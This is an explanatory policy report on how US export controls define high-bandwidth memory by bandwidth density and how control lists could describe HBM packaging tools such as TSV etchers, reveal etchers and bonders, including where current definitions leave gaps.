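# Defining controlled chip-packaging equipment: technical thresholds or named tools

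## How are AI memory stacks assembled, and how does a control list describe a tool?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of thin DRAM dies, connected by wires that run vertically through them and placed next to a processor. DRAM is the ordinary working memory of computers, and a die is a single piece of silicon circuitry cut from a wafer. The processor can fetch data from the stack over far more parallel connections than it could from memory chips elsewhere on the circuit board. AI chips depend on this because a fast processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) puts HBM at half the production cost of an AI chip and attributes 97% of HBM production to three companies: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

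Since December 2024, the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced high-bandwidth memory (HBM), defined by a threshold for bandwidth per unit of area. It also restricts some of the machines used to make HBM. A government that wants to control packaging machines, or a group of governments that wants to count them under an agreement on AI hardware, must first describe them clearly enough for an exporter or inspector to tell whether a particular machine is covered. No single machine makes HBM, so the description has to start from the production line.

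### One stack, step by step

HBM production begins like ordinary DRAM production. *HBM*, an article by Applied Materials, a large supplier of this equipment, gives about 700 process steps for conventional DRAM and around 19 more for HBM, ten on the front of the wafer and nine on the back. These figures exclude the later steps of cutting and stacking the dies.

The most distinctive addition is the through-silicon via (TSV), a vertical metal connection that passes through the die. SK hynix describes making the vias after the transistors and before the wiring layers. The machines for this work appear in *200mm/300mm Silicon-Based TSV Fab Process Modules*, the equipment list of GINTI, a Tohoku University facility. A deep reactive-ion etcher uses plasma to cut narrow holes in the silicon through openings in a hard mask. A chemical vapour deposition chamber lines each hole with an insulator to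 keep copper out of the silicon. A sputtering tool adds a thin metal barrier, an electroplater fills the hole with copper, and a polisher removes the excess from the surface. Applied Materials gives the usual via diameter as 5 micrometres and expects the next generation to shrink to 3 micrometres or less.

Once the wiring layers are complete, an electroplater forms tiny metal bumps on the front of the wafer. A saw trims the wafer's edge so that it will not chip later. A temporary bonder then glues the wafer face down to a carrier wafer, which keeps it from warping once it is thinned. A grinder removes most of the silicon from the back. *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era* (An and Zhao, 2026) reports that the resulting dies are about one twenty-fifth as thick as conventional DRAM. Further etching and polishing expose the buried ends of the vias, a step engineers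 call the reveal. An electroplater then adds a second set of bumps on the back, a debonder removes the carrier, and a dicing saw cuts the wafer into dies.

A bonder stacks the memory dies on a second wafer, the base wafer, whose dies will form the bottom layer of each stack. Workers then mould the whole wafer in resin, grind it to its final height and saw it into finished stacks. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, SK hynix said its current product, HBM4, was 775 micrometres tall, with more than 20,000 TSVs and 16,148 bumps under the base. The 12-die version was in production and a 16-die version was in qualification, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). SK hynix tests each stack before shipping it, because one bad stack would waste the expensive parts around it.

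A different company usually does the last step, mounting the stack and the processor side by side on an interposer, a slab of silicon whose fine wiring connects the two. This step, called 2.5D packaging, also needs bonders. The South Korean maker Hanmi sells equipment for both stages. *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch* (Chiang, 2026) lists its TC Bonder 4 for HBM4 production and five other systems for 2.5D packaging. The word "bonder" therefore applies to at least three types of machine in this process, including the one that only glues a wafer to its carrier temporarily, so a rule on "bonding equipment" without further detail would cover all of them.

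### How the bonders differ

A thermocompression bonder joins dies through small metal bumps by heat and pressure. It picks up a die, aligns its bumps with those below, then presses and heats them until the solder has melted and set. Each die occupies the machine throughout this process, which SK hynix gives as the method's main drawback. Samsung and Micron put a non-conductive film between the dies to fill the gaps, TrendForce reports. SK hynix instead uses mass reflow, which melts many joints at once, and fills the gaps with moulding compound afterwards. An and Zhao describe thermocompression as the method of today's advanced packages, which fits Samsung and Micron better than SK hynix, the leading producer. Anyone who defines a bonder by heat and pressure will have to decide whether to cover the machines that place dies for mass reflow.

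Hybrid bonding uses no bumps. Each surface carries flat copper pads set in an insulator, usually silicon oxide. *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (Woychik, Abdilla and colleagues, 2026), written partly by engineers at the bonder maker Besi, describes the process. A polisher makes both surfaces extremely flat, a plasma activates them, and the bonder aligns them and brings them into contact. The insulators stick at once through weak forces between molecules. The copper joins later, when an oven heats the assembly. SK hynix places the die at room temperature and heats the assembly above 200°C, so the electrical connection forms after the die has left the bonder. The bonder's role is to keep the surfaces clean and place the die accurately.

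With no solder to spread sideways, the connections can sit much closer together. Bond pitch is the centre-to-centre distance between neighbouring connections. SK hynix puts the minimum pitch for its reflow method at about 18 micrometres, and Woychik and colleagues consider hybrid bonding necessary at pitches of about 10 micrometres or less.

Hybrid bonders come in two forms. A wafer-to-wafer machine aligns two whole wafers and joins all their dies in one operation. This gives the best alignment and the highest output, but the machine cannot leave out bad dies. Suppose nine dies in ten work on every wafer and the faults fall at random. A twelve-layer stack made this way works only if all twelve dies are good. The chance of that is 0.9 to the twelfth power, or about 0.28, so nearly three stacks in four would fail unless the design includes spare circuits. A die-to-wafer machine places tested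 dies one at a time, so it can leave out the bad ones, but it is slower and alignment is harder.

Woychik and colleagues think wafer-to-wafer bonding suits some memory stacks, including HBM, because their layers are identical. But Samsung is preparing a die-to-wafer line of about 50 bonders for future HBM and logic chips, according to *Samsung weighs Besi's Korean rivals for 50-bonder hybrid bonding line* (Wang, 2026). It would be rash to write a rule that assumes either method will prevail.

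It is just as unclear when hybrid bonding will take over. Some in the industry expected HBM4 to require it. Evertiq (2025), drawing on a Hanmi press release, reports that JEDEC, the body that sets memory standards, then relaxed the permitted stack height to 775 micrometres, so thermocompression could still be used. A change of a few dozen micrometres in a standard can therefore alter which machine a government should care about. The industry next expected the switch to come with HBM5, but *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing* (Chiang, 2026) reports that cost and process control may delay that too.

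### What a control list does

A control list is a published list of goods, software and technology whose export a government restricts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, maintains the Commerce Control List, which covers commercial and dual-use goods. Each entry has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). *§ 738.2 Commerce Control List (CCL) structure* explains how to read these codes. In 3B001, an entry for chipmaking equipment, the 3 stands for electronics and the B for test, inspection and production equipment. The final digits fall in the range for national security controls. In 3B993, the two nines mark a control that the United States applies unilaterally.

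Below its code, each entry gives a heading, the licence requirements, the available exceptions and a detailed list of items. An exporter selling a bonder compares the machine with these descriptions. If one fits, the exporter notes the reasons for control and looks up the destination on the Country Chart to see whether the sale needs a licence, then checks whether an exception applies. If no entry fits, the machine falls into a residual class, EAR99. It may still need a licence, because some rules depend on the buyer or the use and apply whether or not the machine is on the list.

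A licence requirement does not necessarily block an export, because BIS reviews each application under a stated policy. For advanced HBM bound for China, that policy is a "presumption of denial". *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the requirement and the policy together as a ban in practice. If the same entry had a lenient policy, the machines could be exported and the government would have a file on each. That file would include the licence application, the electronic export declaration and the bill of lading. *Part 772*, the definitions chapter of BIS's regulations, counts all three as export control documents.

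Companies do most of this work. CSIS notes that BIS has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports. Lawyers at SEMI's *ESD Alliance 2026 Export Webinar* (2026), an industry briefing, advised firms to keep a database of their classifications and consult it before each shipment. A compliance officer working from a data sheet will therefore be the first to apply a definition, even one that requires laboratory testing.

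### Five descriptions of one bonder

The Orrin D4 is a hypothetical die-to-wafer hybrid bonder with a placement accuracy of 100 nanometres at three standard deviations. If the machine is well centred and its errors are normally distributed, about 99.7% of dies land within 100 nanometres of their intended position along each axis. A control list could cover this tool in five ways. The entries below and their numbers are also invented.

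| Basis | Invented entry | What an inspector would check |
|---|---|---|
| Measured performance | "Die-to-wafer bonding equipment with a placement accuracy of 150 nm or better at three standard deviations." | A test, or the maker's specification |
| Design feature | "Die-to-wafer bonding equipment with a built-in plasma chamber for activating the surfaces to be joined." | The machine's construction |
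| Type of tool | "Die-to-wafer hybrid bonders." | The process for which the machine is built |
| Listed model or maker | "The Orrin D4 bonder." | The nameplate |
| Intended use | "Any bonding equipment that the exporter knows the buyer will use to assemble HBM." | The buyer's plans |

The entry with the accuracy figure is a parameter-based definition, which covers equipment that meets stated technical values. The entries for hybrid bonders and for the D4 are named-tool definitions, which cover a type or a model regardless of its performance. The last line is an end-use control, which would apply to the D4 even if no list described the machine. A design-feature entry falls between parameter-based and named-tool definitions, because it contains no number but still requires someone to inspect the inside of the machine.

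Drafters can combine these. BIS's definition of advanced-node DRAM, for instance, has three alternative tests. Two measure memory cell area and storage density, and the third counts a design feature, with a threshold of more than 3,000 TSVs per die.

Whether a control list uses technical thresholds or named tools, its drafters also have to decide what counts as one machine. Applied Materials sells Kinex, a die-to-wafer hybrid bonding system it developed with Besi. The company's *Kinex Integrated Die-to-Wafer Hybrid Bonding System* describes the system as fully integrated. An entry for "bonders" could mean the whole system or only the part that places dies.

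### "Designed for", "capable of" and "specially designed"

A rule can also depend on what a machine was originally intended to do, and small differences in wording greatly change which machines it covers. BIS defines "designed or modified" and "capable of" only for its missile-technology entries, but the contrast between them holds generally. Equipment is "designed or modified" for a purpose if its development gave it properties that fit it for that purpose, even if it has other uses. BIS's example is a titanium-coated pump designed for a missile that could also handle other corrosive fluids. Equipment is "capable of" a purpose if it is suitable for it, even if nobody ever configured it that way. For example, a memory circuit built to military specification could run in a guidance system. If Orrin had developed the D4 to assemble optical components, an entry for bonders "designed for" HBM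 would probably not cover it, but an entry for bonders "capable of" HBM assembly would, perhaps along with many others.

"Specially designed" is a term of art with a narrower test that takes more work to apply, and BIS uses the same definition in every ECCN where the term is a control parameter. A complete machine meets the definition if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the performance or function in the entry. BIS gives the example of a garage door opener, which sends a coded signal, as a device for setting off explosives does. An entry for detonating equipment does not cover the opener because it lacks the range and level of coding that such a device needs.

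The definition covers parts, accessories and software made for use with a listed item, unless one of six exclusions applies. One exclusion is for a part that its maker developed as a general-purpose product, with no particular machine in mind. The maker has to show this with documents from the time of development, such as design papers, marketing plans or contracts. A camera inside the D4 might qualify for this exclusion, but the D4 itself could not, because the exclusions do not cover complete machines.

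All tests of design purpose depend on the maker's own descriptions, which are written for customers. Hanmi's announcement called the TC Bonder 4 "dedicated equipment capable of HBM4 production", which gives a regulator evidence of both purpose and capability. A company that expected a "designed for" rule could describe the same hardware as a general-purpose precision bonder.

### Denial and registration

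A government may define a machine to keep it from a buyer, or to know where every such machine is. Denying access favours a narrow definition, because covering a machine by mistake blocks a lawful sale and gives allied governments a reason to object. American practice reflects this. CSIS describes a short list of tools useful only for advanced chips, which BIS restricts throughout China, and a much longer list of tools used for both old and new chips, which it restricts only for particular users and uses.

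With registration, by contrast, omitting a machine is a worse mistake than listing one needlessly. A needless entry means some paperwork for the machine's owner, while a missing machine could be the one that supplies an undeclared factory. A register can therefore be broad, and it loses much of its value if it is not. US encryption rules include a similar system. Under an encryption licensing arrangement, a company may export specified products to specified destinations in unlimited quantities, and generally reports all sales every six months.

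But reports of that kind cover exports, and a register meant to verify an agreement would also have to include machines that stay in the country where they were made. Wang reports that Samsung is considering Korean suppliers as well as the Dutch company Besi for its planned line. A bonder that a Korean firm delivers to Samsung's Pyeongtaek campus crosses no border, so it generates no export declaration.

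## How does memory bandwidth density define HBM?

When BIS restricted the memory itself in December 2024, it defined it by a number. The name "high-bandwidth memory" alone would have left exporters to argue about what it covers. ECCN 3A090.c covers any stack whose memory bandwidth density is greater than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre (GB/s/mm²). An exporter needs a licence to send one to Macau or to any country under a US arms embargo, including China. The entry covers South Korean stacks as well as American ones, because BIS claims jurisdiction over foreign products made with US technology.

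### The formula and its two thresholds

BIS gave its reasons in the preamble to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The definition itself, which BIS reprinted in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is a single division:

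memory bandwidth density = memory bandwidth (GB/s) ÷ area of the stack or package (mm²)

To calculate memory bandwidth density for a bare stack, the exporter divides the stack's bandwidth by its area. If the stack is inside a package, the exporter divides the packaged device's bandwidth by the area of the package. The calculation does not include height or capacity, although BIS uses capacity in its definition of advanced DRAM.

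A data sheet gives the figures needed to calculate a stack's density. Micron's *Integrating and Operating HBM2E Memory* describes a stack with 1,024 data lines, each carrying 3.2 gigabits per second. Multiplying these and dividing by eight to convert bits to bytes gives about 410 GB/s. The stack measures at most 11 by 10 mm, so its density is 410 ÷ 110, or 3.7 GB/s per square millimeter. Data sheets use both bits and bytes, and a clerk who forgot to convert would get a result eight times too high and classify ordinary graphics memory as HBM.

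The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* sets a second threshold, 3.3. A company headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries may ship stacks below 3.3 directly to a packaging site without applying for a licence, provided that it meets conditions on the buyer, the finished product and the counting of stacks. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* treats 3.3 as the limit for exports to China. That reading is too generous, because a seller who cannot meet the conditions still needs a licence for stacks between 2 and 3.3.

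### The calculation for memory on sale

*Intro to HBM* (Greenberg, 2024) compares HBM with three families of ordinary memory: DDR, used in servers and desktop computers; LPDDR, used in phones and laptops; and GDDR, used on graphics cards. The table below applies BIS's formula to all four.

The bandwidths for GDDR6 and GDDR6X come from Micron. The other bandwidths for ordinary memory are the number of data lines multiplied by a common speed, and the areas are typical package sizes, such as 12 by 14 mm for GDDR. For HBM2, the bandwidth comes from Wikipedia's article on HBM and the range of areas from The Next Platform's estimate. The HBM3 bandwidth comes from JEDEC's standard, as reported in Design & Reuse's *JEDEC Publishes HBM3 Update to High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) Standard*. Its area is taken from HBM3E, which Micron lists at 11 by 11 mm. The HBM4 figures come from SK hynix's Hot Chips presentation,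 according to ServeTheHome.

| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density (GB/s/mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5, 16 lines at 6.4 Gb/s | 12.8 | about 126 | 0.1 |
| LPDDR5X, 64 lines at 8.5 Gb/s | 68 | about 174 | 0.4 |
| GDDR6 | 64 | about 168 | 0.4 |
| GDDR6X | 96 | about 168 | 0.6 |
| GDDR7, 32 lines at 32 Gb/s | 128 | about 168 | 0.8 |
| HBM2 | 256 | 100–125 | 2.0–2.6 |
| HBM2E (Micron) | 410 | 110 | 3.7 |
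| HBM3 | 819 | 121 | 6.8 |
| HBM3E (Micron) | 1,200 | 121 | 9.9 |
| HBM4 (SK hynix) | 2,048 | 141 | 14.5 |

Package sizes for ordinary memory vary between products, but this does not change the result. To reach the threshold, the DDR5 chip in the table would have to fit into 6.4 mm², and the GDDR6 chip into 32 mm², less than a fifth of its current area.

The disagreement among sources about the size of HBM4 also matters little. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix shows 16-Hi HBM4 memory for AI accelerators* gives it the same footprint as HBM3E, while SK hynix's presentation gave both 12.4 by 11 mm and 12.8 by 11 mm. The density is 16.9 for the smallest of these areas and 14.5 for the largest.

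Among current products, the best HBM has roughly nineteen times the density of fast graphics memory. The gap is much narrower at the bottom of the HBM range. BIS said that every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded 2, and the table's figures are consistent with that, but HBM2 may exceed that threshold by only a few per cent. The Next Platform, which did not know what areas BIS had used, estimated 3.1 for HBM2, which is well above the range in the table but still under 3.3. An exporter with an old, slow stack would want the maker's drawing before relying on any of these figures.

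The threshold of 2 falls in a gap between products in the table, while the threshold of 3.3 separates grades of HBM. For a stack of 110 mm², 3.3 corresponds to 363 GB/s. JEDEC's original specification for HBM2E allowed 307 GB/s, which would give 2.8, while Micron's version reached 3.7, so two HBM2E stacks can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. BIS's only stated reason for ending the exception at 3.3 is that denser stacks are more sensitive. The threshold is, however, close to what China could make for itself. Grunewald and Akula report that in early 2026 CXMT, the leading Chinese DRAM maker, was producing second-generation HBM comparable to South Korean products of 2016.

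### Why density, and why the gap exists

BIS divided bandwidth by area because it expected chip designers to get around a limit on bandwidth alone by using more, smaller stacks. If it had controlled every stack faster than 400 GB/s, the rule would have covered Micron's HBM2E, but a maker could have sold a stack half the size with half the connections, giving 205 GB/s from 55 mm². That stack would have escaped the rule, and a designer could have used two of them in place of one full-size stack with no loss to the processor and, BIS judged, little extra cost. Under the density rule, the half-size and full-size stacks have the same density, 3.7 GB/s per mm².

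Designers of AI chips are also short of area. HBM has to sit directly against the processor, and SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* explains that only two of the processor's four edges are available for it, because the other two carry connections out of the package. A designer therefore can't make up for low-density memory by adding more of it, so bandwidth density tracks usefulness for AI more closely than the speed of a single stack would.

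The gap between the two groups is so wide for a physical reason. Ordinary memory reaches the processor through a printed circuit board, and Micron puts the practical limit at about 384 data lines per processor. Beyond that limit, a maker can add bandwidth only by driving each line faster, which uses more power and needs elaborate circuits to keep the signal readable. HBM sends its signals across a silicon interposer, whose finer wiring allows 1,024 lines to a single stack, or 2,048 in HBM4. Each line can then run quite slowly. Micron's HBM2E runs its lines at a fifth of the speed of GDDR6 and still delivers more than six times the bandwidth per device.

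A memory bandwidth density above 2 is therefore good evidence that the part was built to sit beside a processor and supply it with data. The exporter does not have to prove anyone's intentions to establish that purpose.

BIS also wrote that DRAM above the threshold counts as HBM whether or not it conforms to the JEDEC standard. Without that sentence, a maker could change a detail of the interface and claim that the product was not HBM. The definition therefore depends almost entirely on the bandwidth density threshold. This could matter in practice, because Huawei announced "proprietary" HBM in September 2025, according to Grunewald and Akula. If a foreign supplier made such a design and US jurisdiction applied, departing from the standard would not exempt the product from the control.

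### Memory already packaged with a processor

The entry does not cover a package containing both HBM and a logic chip if the package's dominant function is processing. BIS excluded these packages because other parts of ECCN 3A090 already control them by their processing performance. It wanted 3A090.c to cover HBM stacks sold as components, since Chinese AI chips relied on imported stacks.

The exclusion needed an exception because every HBM stack contains a logic chip, the base die, which sits at the bottom and handles communication with the processor. An exporter could have claimed that every stack was "HBM packaged with logic", so BIS specified that the entry includes HBM permanently attached to a logic chip designed as a control interface.

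A data sheet can't settle whether a chip attached to HBM is a control interface or a processor, and smugglers quickly exploited this. Grunewald and Akula report that in late 2024 and early 2025 several Taiwanese companies loosely attached Samsung HBM to very simple processors so that buyers in China could detach the memory. The loophole lay in how the product around the memory was described, since the density of the stacks was never in doubt. They add that SemiAnalysis judges this trade to have since been contained, because the companies' revenues have returned to normal.

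Changes in the base die may make the judgement harder. Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup as TSMC and GUC detail HBM4* describes base dies that TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, makes on its logic production lines, including custom versions on one of its most advanced processes. A customer can ask for some computation in a custom base die, and at some point an exporter could argue that the stack is mainly a processor. The stack would then be judged against the processing thresholds, and with only a small amount of computation it might well fall below them.

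For finished accelerators, BIS uses total DRAM bandwidth instead of bandwidth density. In January 2026, it moved to case-by-case review for certain exports to China if the product is below a processing limit and its total DRAM bandwidth is under 6,500 GB/s, which is about the bandwidth of three HBM4 stacks or five of Micron's HBM3E stacks. A total makes sense because the designer has already chosen the number of stacks, and splitting them into smaller ones would not change the sum. Stacks exported separately remain under their own entry, 3A090.c. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that a November 2026 rule on data centres serving Chinese companies leaves out this entry but covers the rest of ECCN 3A090.

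### Could a maker get under the line?

There are two ways to lower the ratio: enlarge the area or reduce the bandwidth.

Enlarging the package to lower bandwidth density is impractical for new products. An HBM4 stack would need a package of 1,024 mm² to fall to 2 GB/s per mm², which is larger than the biggest single processor die that chipmakers can print, about 800 mm² according to The Next Platform. Micron's HBM3E would need 600 mm². But its HBM2E would need only 205 mm², not quite twice its present area. A package 14.5 mm on each side would bring it down to 1.95, because the technical note tells exporters to use the area of the package. No designer would want such a package beside a processor, where it would waste space. But a buyer who planned to cut it open and remove the stack would not mind, and the Taiwanese cases show that buyers will go to such trouble. BIS could close the gap by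 requiring exporters to use the area of the bare stack wherever someone can remove it intact.

SPHBM4, a variant of HBM4 for cheaper packaging, is a less contrived test. Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4* explains that the base die of ordinary HBM has very closely spaced bumps, which suit a silicon interposer or bridge. SPHBM4 uses a different base die with fewer, faster connections, so that the stack can sit on an ordinary organic substrate. A definition based on the number of data lines might not cover it. If SPHBM4 delivers HBM4's bandwidth, the density rule will cover it at any plausible size.

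To get HBM4's density down to 2, its maker would have to run each line at 1.1 gigabits per second instead of 8, losing about 86% of the bandwidth the buyer is paying for. It would be easier to leave the chip unchanged and list a lower speed on the data sheet. Micron's HBM2E accepts any clock frequency from 50 MHz up to its rated maximum. At 50 MHz it delivers about 13 GB/s, which gives a density of 0.12, the same as a DDR5 chip. A stack sold as a slow part could therefore run much faster once the buyer has it.

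The note on HBM does not specify whether "memory bandwidth" means the rated figure or the highest one the silicon can reach. For processors, the same ECCN requires exporters to calculate performance at the highest value theoretically possible. An engineer would assume the maximum for HBM, and BIS presumably would too, but the note should include a sentence specifying this.

Ordinary memory could also reach the threshold. A GDDR graphics memory package of the usual size would need 336 GB/s, or about 84 gigabits per second on each of its 32 lines, which is more than two and a half times the GDDR7 speed in the table. A consumer product built like HBM would get there much sooner. A phone memory of 100 mm² with 512 data lines would need only 3.1 gigabits per second on each, slightly below HBM2E's speed. BIS already allowed for some overlap when it added HBM to an existing temporary licence, by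 providing for controlled stacks that end up in consumer electronics of no concern for advanced AI. The first product with HBM was a gaming chip that AMD sold in 2015. If wide, short connections became normal in phones, a density above 2 would still identify that construction but would no longer be a good guide to the memory's purpose.

### Why the method does not transfer to a machine

For now, 3A090.c works well because it applies to a finished product with essentially one use. A stack's maximum bandwidth and area are fixed when it leaves the factory, and an inspector who doubts the data sheet can measure the stack with a ruler and test it at full speed.

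A bonder has no comparable figure. The invented Orrin D4's placement accuracy of 100 nanometres describes how precisely it places a die under the maker's test conditions. Whether a factory can make a working memory stack with it also depends on how flat the dies are, how clean the copper is, which material fills the gaps and how well the staff have tuned the process. SK hynix lists uneven processing, copper contamination and the warping of thin dies among the difficulties in making HBM. Two factories with identical bonders can therefore have very different yields, and one may have no usable output.

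A product's bandwidth density also doesn't show how advanced the equipment used to make it was. Micron's four-layer and eight-layer HBM2E stacks have the same bandwidth and area, so they have the same density, but the eight-layer stack requires twice as many memory dies to be stacked without a fault. To fit sixteen layers of HBM3E into the height allowed for twelve, SK hynix had to roughly halve the die thickness, the gaps and the bump pitch, and bandwidth density doesn't measure any of these changes. Micron's HBM2E is well over the threshold, yet it connects to its interposer through bumps about 55 micrometres apart, three times the finest pitch SK hynix gives for its reflow method. A factory can therefore make a controlled product with a bonder that is far from the most advanced.

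Equipment specifications are also less closely tied to purpose than memory bandwidth density is. A memory stack with a density of 10 is designed to supply data to a processor, whoever buys it. A bonder that places dies to within 100 nanometres might assemble memory one year and optical components the next, with no change to its specification. A regulator can still set a threshold for placement accuracy, but producing HBM also depends on other capabilities in the factory, and the regulator would need separate evidence about what those are and how good they must be.

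## Which packaging tools do US rules already define, and in what words?

US rules define two packaging tools in detail, both of them etchers. BIS added them to ECCN 3B001 in December 2024, in the same rule that restricted HBM. One etches the holes for through-silicon vias (TSVs), and the other uncovers the buried ends of the vias after grinding. No comparable entry covers the machines that thin, cut or join the dies. The nearest match for a bonder is an old entry for assembly equipment, which by itself doesn't require a licence for China.

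### The etcher that makes the vias

Paragraph 3B001.c.4 covers equipment "designed for" through-silicon via (TSV) etching that meets three values. The wording is from *The Commerce Control List* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, as of 12 August 2026.

The etcher must reach an aspect ratio (the hole's depth divided by its width) of at least 10:1, so a hole 5 micrometres wide would have to be at least 50 micrometres deep. Narrow, deep holes are hard to etch because fresh gas and ions have trouble reaching the bottom and waste products have trouble getting out. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in the rule's preamble that it "believes" this ratio describes the TSVs of advanced packaging but not those of legacy processes.

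Hole depth may vary by no more than 2% across the wafer. Holes that are too shallow will stay buried when later steps expose the deeper ones, and their connections will fail.

The machine must also etch silicon faster than 7 micrometres a minute. A hole 50 micrometres deep takes about seven minutes at that speed and ten at 5 micrometres a minute, so a factory with the slower machine would need 40% more etching chambers for the same output.

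BIS says it included the limits on speed and variation because high-volume manufacturing must meet them to maintain throughput and yield. A slower etcher can therefore make the same via without meeting the definition. A buyer with enough money and floor space could make up the lost throughput by using more machines.

The entry doesn't specify how to measure any of the three values. Etch rate depends on the width and depth of the hole and on how much of the wafer the mask leaves open, so one machine can have several accurate etch rates. The 2% is ambiguous too. Suppose the holes on a wafer range from 49 to 51 micrometres deep. Dividing half the range by the average gives 2%, so the entry covers the machine, but dividing the full range by the average gives 4%, so it doesn't.

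BIS defines measurements more carefully elsewhere in 3B001. It states the overlay error of certain mask-making machines as "mean + 3 sigma", and it specifies the germanium content of the material used to measure one kind of etch selectivity. A similar technical note would correct the problem in c.4. It could name a test hole, such as 5 by 50 micrometres, and require the machine to meet all three values on that hole in a single run.

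### Does 10:1 separate advanced packaging from older processes?

BIS published no dimensions to support its belief about the 10:1 ratio, but the figures given earlier allow a rough test. An HBM4 stack is 775 micrometres tall and has 12 or 16 memory dies on a base die. Vias are usually 5 micrometres wide, shrinking to 3 or less, and can't be much deeper than the finished die is thick.

The table divides the height equally among the dies, first with no gaps between them and then with an assumed gap of 10 micrometres.

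| HBM4 stack | Average die thickness (µm) | Aspect ratio, 5 µm via | Aspect ratio, 3 µm via |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 dies and base, no gaps | 60 | 11.9 | 19.9 |
| 12 dies and base, 10 µm gaps | 50 | 10.1 | 16.8 |
| 16 dies and base, no gaps | 46 | 9.1 | 15.2 |
| 16 dies and base, 10 µm gaps | 36 | 7.2 | 12.1 |

With 5-micrometre vias, the 12-die stack is close to the threshold and the 16-die stack is below it, even assuming no gaps between dies. These are averages, and an individual die may be thicker, but they suggest that current HBM falls on both sides of 10:1 rather than safely above it. The more advanced stack has the lower ratio because fitting more dies into the same height makes each one thinner. Narrower vias raise the ratio, so BIS's belief should hold better for the next generation.

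The other half of the belief, that older products stay below 10:1, depends on the via's width as much as its depth. In silicon 100 micrometres thick, a via 50 micrometres wide has a ratio of 2:1, while one 10 micrometres wide has a ratio of 10:1. An image sensor or interposer with narrow vias in thick silicon could therefore meet the threshold when a very thin memory die did not.

The entry applies to the machine, so it covers an etcher that can reach 10:1 even when the etcher is used to make shallower holes. The weakness is that a maker could design and sell an etcher for ratios up to 8:1, which on these figures could still serve a 16-die HBM4 line.

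An earlier Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) entry covered machines that deposit a thin cobalt layer on metal wiring. BIS meant it for advanced chips, but a commenter pointed out that factories had used such machines for more than a decade on much older chips. BIS accepted the point and removed the entry in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023).

### The etcher that reveals the vias

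Paragraph 3B001.c.3, which covers the reveal etcher, contains hardly any numbers. The etcher removes the thin layer of silicon that the grinder leaves over the ends of the vias.

Uneven grinding makes this difficult. Suppose the remaining layer is 4 micrometres thick at the centre of the wafer and 6 at the edge, and the factory wants every via to stick out by 2. The etcher has to remove 6 micrometres at the centre and 8 at the edge. If it removed 6 everywhere, the vias at the edge would be level with the silicon.

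The entry covers equipment designed for anisotropic dry etching, which means etching with gas or plasma mainly in one direction, if the machine has all four of these features:

- two or more independent radio-frequency sources, which power the plasma
- two or more independent gas sources
- "process uniformity tuning", which BIS defines as compensating for differences in wafer thickness left by grinding
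- endpoint detection for TSV reveal, which tells the machine when to stop

BIS says the last two are needed to remove a very precise thickness at high yield and in high volume. It gives no reason for the first two. Separate power and gas supplies presumably let the operator etch one part of the wafer faster than another, which the tuning requires.

Like the invented plasma-chamber entry for the Orrin D4, this definition is based on design features, so an inspector can check most of it without running a wafer. The drawback is that c.3 doesn't specify how well any feature must work, so a crude thickness correction qualifies just as an excellent one does.

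Paragraph c.3 is narrow because it links endpoint detection to TSV reveal. Endpoint detection alone would be a poor test, because ECCN 3B991, a much older and weaker entry, also lists it as a feature of ordinary plasma etchers. A machine must have all four features to be covered by c.3, so an etcher with a single gas source falls outside the paragraph however well it works, as does a machine that dissolves the silicon in liquid. 3B001 does cover some wet etchers, but only those that remove silicon-germanium far faster than silicon, a process unrelated to vias.

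A maker could also ship the etcher without its endpoint sensor and let the buyer fit one later. BIS guidance now partly addresses this by treating it as a warning sign if a customer asks for service on a machine that a third party has altered, after export, for a more advanced use that would normally need a licence.

### What the two entries require

An exporter needs a licence to send either etcher to any destination for which advanced HBM also needs one, including China. The requirement can also apply to foreign-made etchers if they contain a chip made with US tools or technology. Because American tools are common in chip factories, BIS tells sellers to assume that any chip meets this condition unless they can show otherwise. Exporters in certain allied countries, or in countries with equivalent controls, are exempt.

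The review policy for c.4 is milder than the one for advanced HBM. BIS considers applications case by case if the destination is the only reason a licence is needed. The policy can be much stricter if a BIS rule on end uses or named buyers also applies.

### Bonders, grinders and saws

Entries 3B001, 3B993 and 3B994 do not name thermocompression bonders, hybrid bonders, wafer bonders, grinders or dicing saws. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers the equipment in the last two entries useful for both advanced and older chips. The August 2026 text includes the 2025 amendments and those made in 2026 up to that date. BIS changed the regulations again in November, but the summary of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) deals with data centres and advanced chips and mentions no packaging machine.

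Some of these tools fit descriptions in 3B991, which carries only anti-terrorism controls. BIS wrote in 2023 that exports of equipment in this entry to China remain generally uncontrolled. The table shows where the main packaging tools fall.

| Tool | Closest description | Licence for China based on destination alone? |
|---|---|---|
| TSV etcher | 3B001.c.4, if it meets all three values | Yes |
| Reveal etcher | 3B001.c.3, if it has all four features | Yes |
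| Grinder or dicing saw for thin wafers | 3B991.b.1.k.1, perhaps | No |
| Die bonder | 3B991.b.3.a, if it meets the conditions | No |
| Machine that makes several bonds at once | 3B991.b.3.b | No |
| Temporary bonder | None by name | No |

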